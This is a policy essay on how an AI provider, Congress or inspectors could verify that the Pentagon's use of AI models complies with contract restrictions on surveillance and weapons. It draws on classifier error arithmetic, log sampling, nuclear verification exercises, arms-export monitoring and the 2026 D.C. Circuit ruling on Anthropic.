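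A later ruling reportedly ordered the agencies to re-engineer their filters, but the opinion was still classified in May, according to The American Prospect (2026). Representative Thomas Massie read a secret surveillance court opinion in April, while Congress was debating whether to renew Section 702. He could say little publicly except that it "raises serious concerns" about the FBI (Daily Caller News Foundation, 2026). In June the Cato Institute (2026) reported that Senator Ron Wyden had failed to get an opinion released, three days before the law was due to expire.

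A provider that relied on the same process could wait more than a year to learn of a breach. Under the log-review protocol, it would receive the fixed sentences within a month, though with far less detail.

### The official overseers in late 2026

Official overseers have an important advantage over a provider's reviewers because the law can entitle them to records from every vendor's model. They also answer to the public rather than to a company. The table compares the four most relevant overseers.

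| Overseer | Main powers | Limits for military AI | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Audits programmes and demands records | The defence secretary can halt work that touches operations or intelligence | The president dismissed the incumbent in January 2025 |
| Congressional committees | Compel testimony and control funding | Members can seldom publish what they learn | Both chambers are about to change hands |
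| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Approves surveillance procedures and orders changes | No authority over purchased data or AI contracts | Section 702 has expired, but collection continues |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reads classified files and publishes reports | Can advise but not give orders | One member, two short of a quorum |

The surveillance court has had the most direct effect, because the government has needed its approval every year and the court can refuse. No usage restriction in a published AI contract needs a judge's approval. The court's role depends on Section 702, which lapsed in June. Existing orders let collection continue until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports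 that some senators want to renew the law through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Congressional committees can ask about surveillance and weapons, but they have to know what to ask for. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) found that the Pentagon's inventories of AI systems are secret and that Congress often lacks even basic information about which systems the military is adopting.

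The privacy board used to supply some of that knowledge on surveillance. In a brief that the Brennan Center has published, members of Congress told an appeals court that the board was "indispensable" to their oversight. The board has five seats and needs three members to do business. In early 2025, President Trump removed two members and the chair left as planned, leaving one Republican, The Record reported. Travis LeBlanc, one of the removed members, told Tech Policy Press that the remaining member could issue statements only in her own name. The board's staff could finish projects that members had already approved, including the April 2026 report on Section 702, but the board cannot open a new one on military AI. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that civil liberties groups doubted the April report's findings.

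A federal judge ruled for the two dismissed members in May 2025, but their case was still in court this November, when James (2026) argued for them in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Their prospects have looked worse since June, when the Supreme Court struck down a 91-year-old precedent that had protected members of independent agencies (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Even a win would not restore the quorum. The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) let the other dismissed member, Edward Felten, serve only until January 29, 2026, so LeBlanc's return would bring the board to two members.

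Of the four, the Pentagon's inspector general seems best placed to run the log review. The office already has cleared auditors, and its authority covers both surveillance and weapons. If the defence secretary blocks an audit on security grounds, the Inspector General Act requires the inspector general to tell Congress, so outsiders with clearances would at least learn of the refusal. But the president can dismiss the inspector general. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the review by law and having the findings sent to its committees and the provider at the same time.

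### Whistleblowers and interviews

Staff who did work that was never logged can report it, whereas a log review would miss it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, unlike most of the hardware in their framework. They propose channels through which staff can report a specific kind of violation to an authorised recipient instead of the press.

American law provides parts of such a channel. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code protects employees of defence contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other recipients about violations of law or gross mismanagement related to a defence contract. Work for intelligence agencies falls under separate rules. A lawful use that breaks only a usage restriction might fit none of the protected categories, so the researcher who saw the protest search could be taking a serious risk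 by reporting it. The parties could partly fix this in the contract by protecting reports of such breaches and naming a cleared official to receive them.

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these programmes work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 95 per cent with 300 participants but less than 10 per cent with ten. Training a leading model in secret would need a large workforce, whereas one analyst and a supervisor could compile a dossier. People in secret units are also likely to share views about what the mission justifies, so their decisions about reporting would not really be independent.

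Reviewers could interview randomly chosen staff rather than rely on volunteers. They could ask each person the same questions separately, such as whether anyone had used the model on a system outside the declared list, and look for inconsistencies. But interviews work only if the participants cannot lie convincingly, and those in Microsoft's first review did not uncover the Israeli military's archive of phone calls.

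Both methods can do harm. A channel without limits could leak unrelated secrets or help a foreign intelligence service find recruits. Baker and colleagues warn that improved lie detection could be abused, and a host could also use the interviews to identify disloyal staff. If reviewers interviewed people only after a tip, the host would have a short list of suspects, so reviewers should interview a few people at random every month.

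## Interpreting a result and responding to it

Automatic monitors and cleared reviewers both make mistakes, and even a very accurate classifier makes thousands of them in a log of millions of requests. Before a provider accuses the military of breaking a usage restriction, it needs to know how likely the reported breach is to be real.

### Why a simple red light would always be on

Users of a hypothetical network send the model 10 million requests a month, 10 of them forbidden. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of permitted ones will flag about 10 forbidden requests and about 10,000 permitted ones each month. Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct, because there are about a million permitted requests for every forbidden one.

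If a single flag turns on a red light, the light will be on every month, even when nobody has broken the rule. For the light to stay off in 95 per cent of months without a violation, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one permitted request in 195 million.

Even if a simple program checks approvals, the classifier's mistakes can still produce false exceptions. An analyst who asks the model to tidy up a list of spare parts has no reason to get a second official's approval. If the classifier mistakes this for a search about an American, the program will look for an approval, find none and report an exception.

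The designers could make the light come on only when the number of flags passes a limit. A month without breaches produces about 10,000 false flags, typically varying by about 100 either way. With a limit of 10,200, the light would come on in about 2 per cent of such months, and ten real breaches would raise that chance only to about 3 per cent. The light would have an even chance of coming on if there were about 200 breaches in a month. A new military operation could also change the number of false flags by more than 200.

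Raising the score at which the classifier flags a request works better. The error rates in this table are invented, and the parties would have to measure the real ones with planted requests.

| Score threshold | Permitted requests wrongly flagged | Forbidden requests caught | False flags a month | True flags a month | Chance of catching at least one of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 10,000 | 9.9 | Over 99.9% |
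| Medium | 1 in 100,000 | 60% | 100 | 6 | Over 99.9% |
| High | 1 in 10 million | 30% | 1 | 3 | 97% |

At the high threshold, the classifier misses most forbidden requests but would still probably catch at least one of the ten. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a usage classifier may be able to tolerate a high rate of misses, and this is one reason it might. But the 97 per cent chance of catching at least one assumes that the misses are independent. If one analyst words all ten requests the same way, the classifier could miss them all. It would also have only a 30 per cent chance of catching a single forbidden request, and the light would still come on in about 63 per cent of months with no forbidden requests.

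Someone therefore has to read the flagged requests before the light changes. At the low threshold, with two minutes per request, that would take about 330 hours a month, or two people working full time. They would read about 16 times as many requests a year as the number of searches the FBI made about Americans in 2025.

A second, slower model could screen the flags before people read them. If it dismissed 99 per cent of the false ones and kept 95 per cent of the true ones, people would have about 110 requests to read, nine of them real breaches. But the second model has to make different mistakes from the first, and two models trained on the same examples would probably misclassify the same requests. The monitor should release a result only after people have reviewed the remaining flags, so that a red light means a person has confirmed a breach.

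### What a random sample can find

Reviewers can also ignore the classifier and read requests at random. If a share *p* of requests is forbidden, the chance that *n* random requests are all permitted is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one breach, that number has to fall to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Share of requests forbidden | Forbidden requests among 10 million | Random requests needed |
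|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 500,000 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | About 3 million |

A small sample would find a systematic breach. Suppose an integrator configures its software to pass targets to weapons without recording an officer's decision, affecting one request in 100. Reviewers would probably find an example within 300 requests. To find one of ten forbidden dossiers, they would need to read about 3 million requests (2.6 million if they never draw the same one twice). Reading 3 million would take 50,000 hours at a minute each. Sampling therefore seems better suited to the restriction on weapons, where a missing human decision is likely to be built into the system, than to the restriction on surveillance, which a single analyst can break in an afternoon.

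A clean result from a small sample proves little. If reviewers find no breach in 200 random requests, they can be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about 1.5 per cent of all requests were forbidden. The month's log could still contain almost 149,000 forbidden requests.

Reviewers would learn more by sampling where breaches are likely. If the classifier's 10,000 or so flags include all ten forbidden requests, reading about 2,600 flags chosen at random gives the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Reviewers should also read a few hundred unflagged requests, in case the classifier misses a common type of breach.

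The formula assumes that the log is complete, that every request is equally likely to be chosen and that the host cannot alter the log after the draw. It also assumes that reviewers recognise every breach, which is probably the least realistic assumption. If they recognise only half of the breaches, the sample has to double, to about 6 million requests in the hardest case. If the host's redactions hide whatever makes a request forbidden, reviewers will miss the breach however large the sample is.

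### Trust and confidence

A small clean sample may satisfy a provider that already thinks well of the military. Researchers at King's College London, who worked with Britain and Norway on this question, would say that such a provider has trust but little confidence. They defined confidence as what you know to be true based on evidence, and trust as what you believe to be true because you expect the other side's motives and intentions to be good.

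The UK-Norway Initiative distinguishes trust in another state from confidence in detecting its violations, and points out that a state can have a great deal of one and almost none of the other. Amodei's belief that a human had made the final decision at Minab rested mostly on trust. The initiative says a verification regime should produce high confidence however much the parties trust each other, and it warns that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust for confidence. But familiarity also helps, because an inspector who knows a site's routine is more likely to notice a departure from it.

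The King's researchers studied these effects in student exercises held in Norway from 2013. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, counted eight exercises. Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, drew on six of them, with participants from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. The students attended lectures and a briefing on their rights as inspectors. The organisers controlled the technical information the students received and the human factors that might affect their trust, then collected their views through questionnaires, interviews and focus groups.

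*Seminar on disarmament in Oslo* (Sahling, 2014) describes the 2014 exercise, in which an emergency had blacked out the cameras at a store for nuclear weapon components. The students had to verify that nothing illegal had happened during the blackout and that every component was in its place. They negotiated for access with British and Norwegian experts, who played the operators, and tried to reconstruct events from what the operators told them. A Scotland Yard detective and a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq taught the students methods.

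Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues (2018) published the results in *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. Brunts (2020), who reviewed the book, thought they made a solid case that trust had a "subtle but powerful role" in the inspectors' judgements. This is plausible, since students who could not see what had happened had to decide whether to believe the operators' explanation, but it does not mean that trust made their judgements more accurate. They also call for more research on hostile relationships and deception, where Brunts expects trust to matter much more.

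A monitor that goes offline for six hours after a power cut would present the same problem. The students could count the components afterwards, but the provider couldn't count requests that nobody logged. It would need a separate record, such as the vendor's bill or the hashes from a gateway at the data centre's boundary. Without one, it would have to take the host's word for what happened.

### How a dispute over equipment damaged an exercise

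The American and British exercise of 2010 and 2011 shows how inspectors and hosts can lose trust in each other even when nobody is cheating. Hauck and Russell (2016), in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, describe how the Americans played a fictional country, Tachonia, which would monitor the dismantlement of a warhead belonging to another fictional country, Avalonia, played by the British.

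The teams spent 18 months negotiating an agreement and its procedures, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The monitoring visit took place in November 2011 at Burghfield, a working British warhead plant. The device was a mock-up with real fissile material and simulated explosives. To control what went in and out, the teams surrounded the work with cameras, seals, radiation detectors and panels that would show tampering. *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (Tanner, Benz and colleagues, 2014) reports general agreement that the approach was effective but that the individual technologies needed more development.

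The friction came from the monitors' authentication tests. In passages quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Hauck and Russell explain that the monitors did not expect to have to justify these tests or their choice of equipment. The hosts expected an equal part in the work, partly because they feared a false alarm, since a badly handled test "could result in wrongful non-verification of the treaty". The monitors found the hosts' requests "intrusive and controlling" and rebuffed them, and the hosts began to doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate. In the King's researchers' terms, this was a loss of trust, because the hosts had learned nothing new about the equipment.

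Both sides had a reasonable case, since a monitor who explains every test in advance may show the host how to pass it, while a host with no say in the testing could be accused because somebody mishandled a device. An agreement on monitoring AI use could give the host the right to attend each test and receive written reasons afterwards, but not to veto the result.

Two earlier exercises suggest how a host should explain an alarm. At Burghfield in 2002, the host let briefed staff answer the visitors' questions, and the staff revealed nothing sensitive. At Pantex, an American warhead plant, the hosts prepared scripted answers for a visit in 2006. The visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real employees, but grew more confident as they received more information. A military customer that answers a query about its log with a prepared statement could raise the same suspicion. It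 would do better to let someone who knows the system answer questions within agreed limits.

### A response ladder agreed in advance

The parties should write down how they will respond to a red light before one occurs. Baker and colleagues list increasingly serious responses to an ambiguous finding, from asking for clarification to turning off computers while an investigation continues. The ladder below adapts this idea to a military contract, with deadlines that are only examples.

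| Step | What happens | Deadline | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fault check | Both sides examine the clocks, settings and software versions | 3 days | No fault explains the result |
| 2. Repeat measurement | A different classifier reads the same log, and reviewers draw a new sample | 10 days | The exception remains, or the result is unclear |
| 3. Cleared review | An independent third party with clearances reads the entries and questions staff | 30 days | The reviewers confirm a serious breach, or one the host has not corrected |
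| 4. Suspension | The host turns off the affected function | 90 days | The breach continues |
| 5. Termination | The provider ends the contract, and the host removes the model by an agreed date | Set in the contract | None |

The host should lock the log before the fault check begins, so that nobody can alter the evidence while repairing the equipment. The fault check would probably resolve many alarms. For example, a clock that is an hour slow could make every approval look late.

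Repeating a radiation measurement helps because random variation tends to average out, but running the same classifier again on the same log may only repeat the same mistake. A second check should therefore use a classifier built by different developers and trained on different examples.

The cleared review is the first step at which outsiders read real requests. Scher and Thiergart warn that checking flagged requests without leaking sensitive information may be difficult for political and security reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with the host's staff who know the work best and involving others only if necessary. They would also let tests release more information as an investigation escalates. On a classified network, the contract would have to specify in advance what extra information reviewers could release, such as whether they found one breach or more than a hundred.

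One red light should never lead straight to suspension. Even if the whole process produced a false alarm for an honest host in only 2 per cent of months, that host would have more than a one-in-five chance of at least one in a year.

A suspension should also be narrow, because stopping a whole targeting system during a battle could get people killed, and an officer would be unlikely to obey a clause that required it. If analysts have been tracing Americans without approval, the host could turn off that function and leave the rest of the system running. The host would have to do this itself, because the Pentagon feared Anthropic would have that kind of switch.

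### What happens if the government ignores the contract

Tillipman's analysis, published in March 2026, gives good reason to doubt the last two steps. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep doing the work and seek relief later, and the remedy is usually money. A ruling could come months or years after the contested use. Money is also a poor remedy here, since a provider has no obvious financial loss when an analyst compiles a dossier.

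Many military AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal procurement rules. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic one in July 2025, with a ceiling of $200 million. The law on contract disputes does not cover these agreements, so a provider has only the remedies it negotiated. It can negotiate a ladder of responses, but if it forgets to ask for one, it may have no remedy. If the model reaches the military through an integrator, the provider's agreement with the government may not govern that use, so the integrator's contracts need the same terms.

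Tillipman also argues that termination comes too late, because the forbidden use has already happened. Termination may also be unavailable. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

Later events support her doubts. Even though the government wanted to stop using Claude, the Pentagon was still moving its last classified work to other vendors more than six months after the president's order. A provider that terminated a contract against the government's wishes should expect the transition to take at least as long.

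A provider that runs the servers can act sooner, as Microsoft did when it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's services. However, a Pentagon contract that allows any lawful use may not permit this, and the provider cannot do it on an air-gapped network.

The first three steps are more dependable because they require access to evidence but not a court ruling. The parties could strengthen the later steps by attaching automatic consequences. For example, the contract could let the provider withhold new versions of the model while a serious breach remains uncorrected. This would not interrupt an operation, but it would put pressure on the Pentagon because an old model soon falls behind its competitors. The Pentagon could, however, switch vendors. The contract could also require the third party to send its finding to the relevant congressional committees on a fixed date, whether or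 not the department agrees.

### Ambiguous results and refused inspections

In June 2005, American and British experts gathered at an American weapons laboratory for a measurement campaign called Rocky Ridge. They measured classified and unclassified objects, discussed their findings, and then saw a set of declarations like those in an arms treaty. For each declaration, the group had to agree whether the measurements were consistent with it, inconsistent with it or insufficient to judge it. They learned what the objects were only after they had done this, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration.

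An AI monitor should also be able to report "cannot tell". If it can report only "violation" or "no violation", a six-hour gap in the log will lead to either an accusation or false reassurance. But a host that wanted to hide something could create frequent gaps in the log so that the monitor kept reporting "cannot tell".

A limit on unresolved months would make this harder. If ordinary faults leave 5 per cent of an honest host's months unresolved, the chance of three or more such months in a year is only about 2 per cent. A third could therefore trigger a cleared review, even if each had an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues would go further and allow partial penalties, to deter a state from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. In a military contract, a partial penalty might be a delay in the next version of the model.

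The agreement needs a separate rule for refused inspections. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The second option suits a military customer better, because an honest customer will sometimes have a good reason to refuse. If the inspector thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a customer is cheating, and cheating customers refuse half of all inspections while honest ones refuse a tenth, a refusal raises that chance only to about 5 per cent.

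The contract could let the host postpone a review once, for up to 30 days, without giving a reason. Postponing a warhead inspection gives the host time to move the warhead, but postponing a log review is less risky if the host has already given the inspector a cryptographic commitment to the log's contents. If the host still refuses after 30 days, or did not provide the commitment on time, the third party should report a procedural breach. The provider could then withhold new versions, as it would after a confirmed serious violation, but it should not claim publicly that the reviewers found one.

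## What warhead verification cannot supply

The idea of treating a refused inspection as a breach comes from nuclear arms control, as do many other procedures an AI monitor would need. Nuclear verification has a good record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed non-proliferation treaties, American and Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure. States are known to have attempted at most a few serious violations under those systems, and verification caught all of them, although the record would not include violations that nobody discovered. Under weaker systems, inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

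Baker applies these lessons to only one AI activity, training models on large numbers of specialised chips, with the checks built into the chips. One of Baker's sample rules would require developers to train models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. An inspector could confirm compliance without learning whom an army later used the weapons against. But some of the nuclear methods do not work for checking how people use a finished model.

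### No object to count and no signal to detect

Torland had ten Odin bombs, and an inspector with enough access could have counted them. Plutonium gives off the same gamma rays whoever measures it. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, point out that arms-control checks rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can validate against objective standards. They argue that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance.

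The lack of an objective standard is at least as serious a problem for judging how people use models as for judging how models behave. Two honest experts could read the full record of a search for phones that were at a protest and disagree about whether it was surveillance, because the answer depends on the analyst's purpose and what the law allows.

The parties can partly make up for this by writing the rule as an operation on data, such as linking one phone's locations, and then testing whether reviewers apply it consistently. Two teams could separately judge the same 200 invented log entries. If they disagree about 40, the rule is too vague to support an accusation, but if they disagree about only two, it is probably precise enough. A precise rule would still not cover everything the public is worried about, because it would miss a new surveillance technique that nobody had thought to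 describe.

In 2009 the inspectors had to confirm a single event that lasted several days. A usage restriction has no such end point, and the inspector has to show that something never happened. This is possible in principle, as it is already done for nuclear tests. An international network of 300 sensor stations picks up the acoustic waves and airborne particles that explosions produce, and analysts work out where they came from. If the stations record nothing, that is good evidence that nobody has set off a sizeable nuclear bomb anywhere. But a forbidden request on an air-gapped network produces no signal that anyone outside could pick up.

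The closest substitute for seismic monitoring is a gateway that records a trace of every request to the model. No state can stop a large underground explosion from shaking the ground, but the host controls the building and could add a route around the gateway. Nuclear inspectors also receive tips about secret sites from national intelligence agencies. A provider looking for an undeclared copy of its model has to rely on whistleblowers and journalists instead, because the intelligence agencies belong to the government it is checking.

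Building an extra warhead takes fissile material and somewhere to build it, and inspectors can watch for both, but copying a model takes only access to the weights and a large enough drive. For the largest models, which need expensive servers, encrypting the weights for approved chips and then counting the chips would be a reasonable substitute. It would not work for a small model that runs on a laptop.

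AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons, which evolved over decades. Fujimoto and Benz note that the technology may have changed by the time negotiators finish. The American and British teams needed 18 months to agree on the procedures for their 2011 exercise. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Eighteen months later, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work on Anthropic's models to other companies. An agreement about one model could be obsolete before anyone signed it. An agreement about the gateway, the list of questions and the approval of updates would last longer because it could still apply after a change of vendor.

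Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. This lesson carries over well to AI, since a military customer could try a monitor first on an unclassified network, where a mistake would reveal much less.

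### Why a state lets inspectors in

Luvania's inspectors were in Torland because Torland had invited them. Under the treaties between Washington and Moscow, each government accepted inspectors partly so that it could send its own. Baker adds that weak verification can tempt a state to cheat first, for fear that the other side will. Good verification therefore protected both governments from that danger.

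The Pentagon has no such reason to admit a provider's inspectors. The provider earns money from the customer it is checking, so it may prefer not to find a breach. If it has lost the contract to a rival, it may have the opposite incentive.

The customer can also replace the provider. In February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, though he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite". Anthropic conceded in its appeal that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Tillipman reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." A provider that asks for inspections is therefore competing with companies that may not ask for them.

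A provider with an unusually good model still has some bargaining power, but only until a competitor catches up. In August, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model in sensitive settings while defending its designation of the company as a risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Inspections do not always have to be reciprocal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five members keep their nuclear weapons, while most of the world's states give up such weapons and accept inspections. In return, the states without weapons get help with civil nuclear energy and some assurance about their neighbours. An AI provider could also offer the Pentagon something for accepting inspections, such as attested proof that nobody had altered the model since the Pentagon tested it.

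That might not be enough to win a contract. A law requiring the same monitor from every vendor would work better, since no company could gain an advantage by leaving it out. Such a law might not last, but treaties can lapse too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Who should decide, and who should check

The Pentagon argues that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Congress makes the laws and funds the armed forces, courts interpret the laws, and officers who break them can face a court martial. On this view, a vendor that adds its own limits is making military policy without answering to any of these. The Pentagon has named eight companies with agreements for its classified networks, so officers might have to follow eight sets of rules during a war. Another vendor might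 also have very different politics from Anthropic's and refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" in a post quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). In his public refusal of February 26, Amodei accepted the general principle that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

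The case for an outside check is that a promise to act lawfully means little if the people who want to act also decide, in secret, what is lawful. A court outside the executive branch found that the FBI's procedures for searches under Section 702 had violated the Fourth Amendment. Courts may be less willing to supervise military AI. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation of Anthropic and was reluctant to take on "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reported.

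The Pentagon's argument is about who should write the rules. Someone can accept that elected officials should write them and still believe that someone outside the chain of command should check whether the military follows them. The argument therefore seems strong against a limit invented by a company, but much weaker against an independent check on the Pentagon's own rules.

The inspector could be someone other than the provider. An inspector general or a body that answers to Congress has a better claim to read military logs, and could give the provider only the result. Tillipman also thinks Congress and the courts should answer these questions, because the procurement system was never built to handle them.

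### What the D.C. Circuit ruled

The appeals court's decision of September 25, 2026 is the most important ruling so far on a vendor's control over its model. The judges voted two to one to let the Pentagon exclude Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt" or otherwise manipulate its use.

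Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority held that the Act does not require a bad motive, and that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The quotation is from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

According to the court's opinion, Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks. These restrictions blocked requests from government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract prohibited the use of Claude in a military operation abroad left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

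Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this reasoning, an air-gapped network does not end a vendor's influence, because the military will eventually need the next version.

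The court ruled on whether the Pentagon could exclude a product. It did not have to decide whether the military obeys usage restrictions, or whether a contract may let an outsider check compliance. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. A month earlier, Judge Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation.

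Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the Act covers intentionally subversive and deceptive acts and that Congress did not mean it to reach a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words suggest a narrower purpose.

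The decision may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

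### Would a monitor that cannot stop the model be acceptable?

A monitor that only records would ease the fear of a remote switch. But it would not remove the trained restrictions or settle the disputed contract term, and the court relied on both. The Pentagon excluded Claude even though Claude Gov's existing safeguard could also only record.

The restrictions trained into the model need a separate remedy. Before accepting each new version, the military could test it on 1,000 lawful requests that military staff had written in secret. If the model refused none of them, and they were typical of real work, the military could be 95 per cent confident that it would refuse fewer than about three in 1,000 such requests. The military would have this evidence before the provider asked it for any in return.

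The Pentagon could accept the contract term more easily if the monitor checked the Pentagon's own rules, such as the approvals that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons. The company would then be asking for evidence without adding a limit of its own. OpenAI's agreement already refers to the department's laws and policies, so the Pentagon is willing to put them in a contract.

A monitor could still create a new legal problem. The Act's definition covers extracting data and surveilling a product's use, and a monitor that reported directly to a vendor might appear to do both. A court might well decide that a monitor the Pentagon had agreed to falls outside that definition, but having the military release the agreed answer itself would be safer.

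The ruling also makes withholding new versions of the model a less attractive penalty for a breach. The court said the military cannot manage without new versions, so the Pentagon could describe this penalty as denying it a working system. Reporting the breach to congressional committees would put less pressure on the Pentagon but would avoid that objection.

Even with these changes, some officials might see any question from a vendor as interference, as Michael seems to have done after the Maduro operation.

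### How the United States checks weapons it has sold

Arms exports are in one way a closer precedent than nuclear treaties, because a supplier inspects a sovereign buyer without being inspected in return. The Arms Export Control Act requires the US government to monitor whether buyers comply with conditions on the use, transfer and security of weapons. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers government-to-government sales, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers sales by private companies. Buyers in government-to-government sales agree to inspections as a condition of the sale.

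Golden Sentry gives most equipment only routine checks. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles, American staff inspect the storage site and compare serial numbers with their records. Blue Lantern staff mostly check whether the buyer is genuine and whether the goods reached the right place. They do a few hundred checks a year, compared with tens of thousands of licences.

Even counting weapons is difficult during a war. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that, as of June 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1.0 billion (59 per cent) of the $1.7 billion in sensitive equipment sent to Ukraine. An overdue inventory does not mean the equipment was stolen, and the inspector general did not investigate whether any had been. American staff could not safely visit the front, so the Pentagon gave Ukrainian forces barcode scanners and let them report serial numbers themselves.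 A military customer that supplies its own AI logs would similarly be providing the evidence of its own compliance.

These programmes reveal much less about how buyers use the equipment. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined American equipment in Central America. It found that the Pentagon had not evaluated whether Golden Sentry gave reasonable assurance that recipients used equipment only for its intended purpose. In 2018 Guatemala had sent armed jeeps, supplied by the United States to fight drug trafficking, to the offices of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission. Unlike the jeeps, which passers-by could see in the street, an analyst's misuse of a model would be invisible to anyone outside the classified network.

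The United States tried more directly to check how its weapons were used in February 2024, when President Biden required countries receiving them to promise in writing to follow international humanitarian law. In May the State Department reported that it was reasonable to assess that Israel had used American weapons in some instances in ways inconsistent with that law or with best practice for protecting civilians. But Israel had not shared complete information, so the department could not verify whether its forces had used American weapons in particular alleged violations. The department still accepted Israel's assurances as credible. The Trump administration withdrew the requirement in February 2025.

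Buyers of American weapons have also worried about hidden control. Some Europeans feared that Washington could remotely disable their F-35 fighters, and in March 2025 the Pentagon office that manages the aircraft denied that the F-35 had a kill switch. The jets still depend on American software updates and spare parts, much as the US military depends on an AI developer for new versions of its model. But replacing F-35s would be much harder for a European air force than replacing Claude was for the Pentagon.

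The United States pays for many of Israel's weapons, can stop deliveries and has its own intelligence agencies, yet it did not get complete information about how Israel used those weapons. An AI company has far less power over the Pentagon, so a right to ask questions after the sale is unlikely to be enough. Unlike most exported weapons, an AI model can be run inside software that logs every request. Before signing a contract, a provider can ask the military to keep those logs and let an independent inspector test them.
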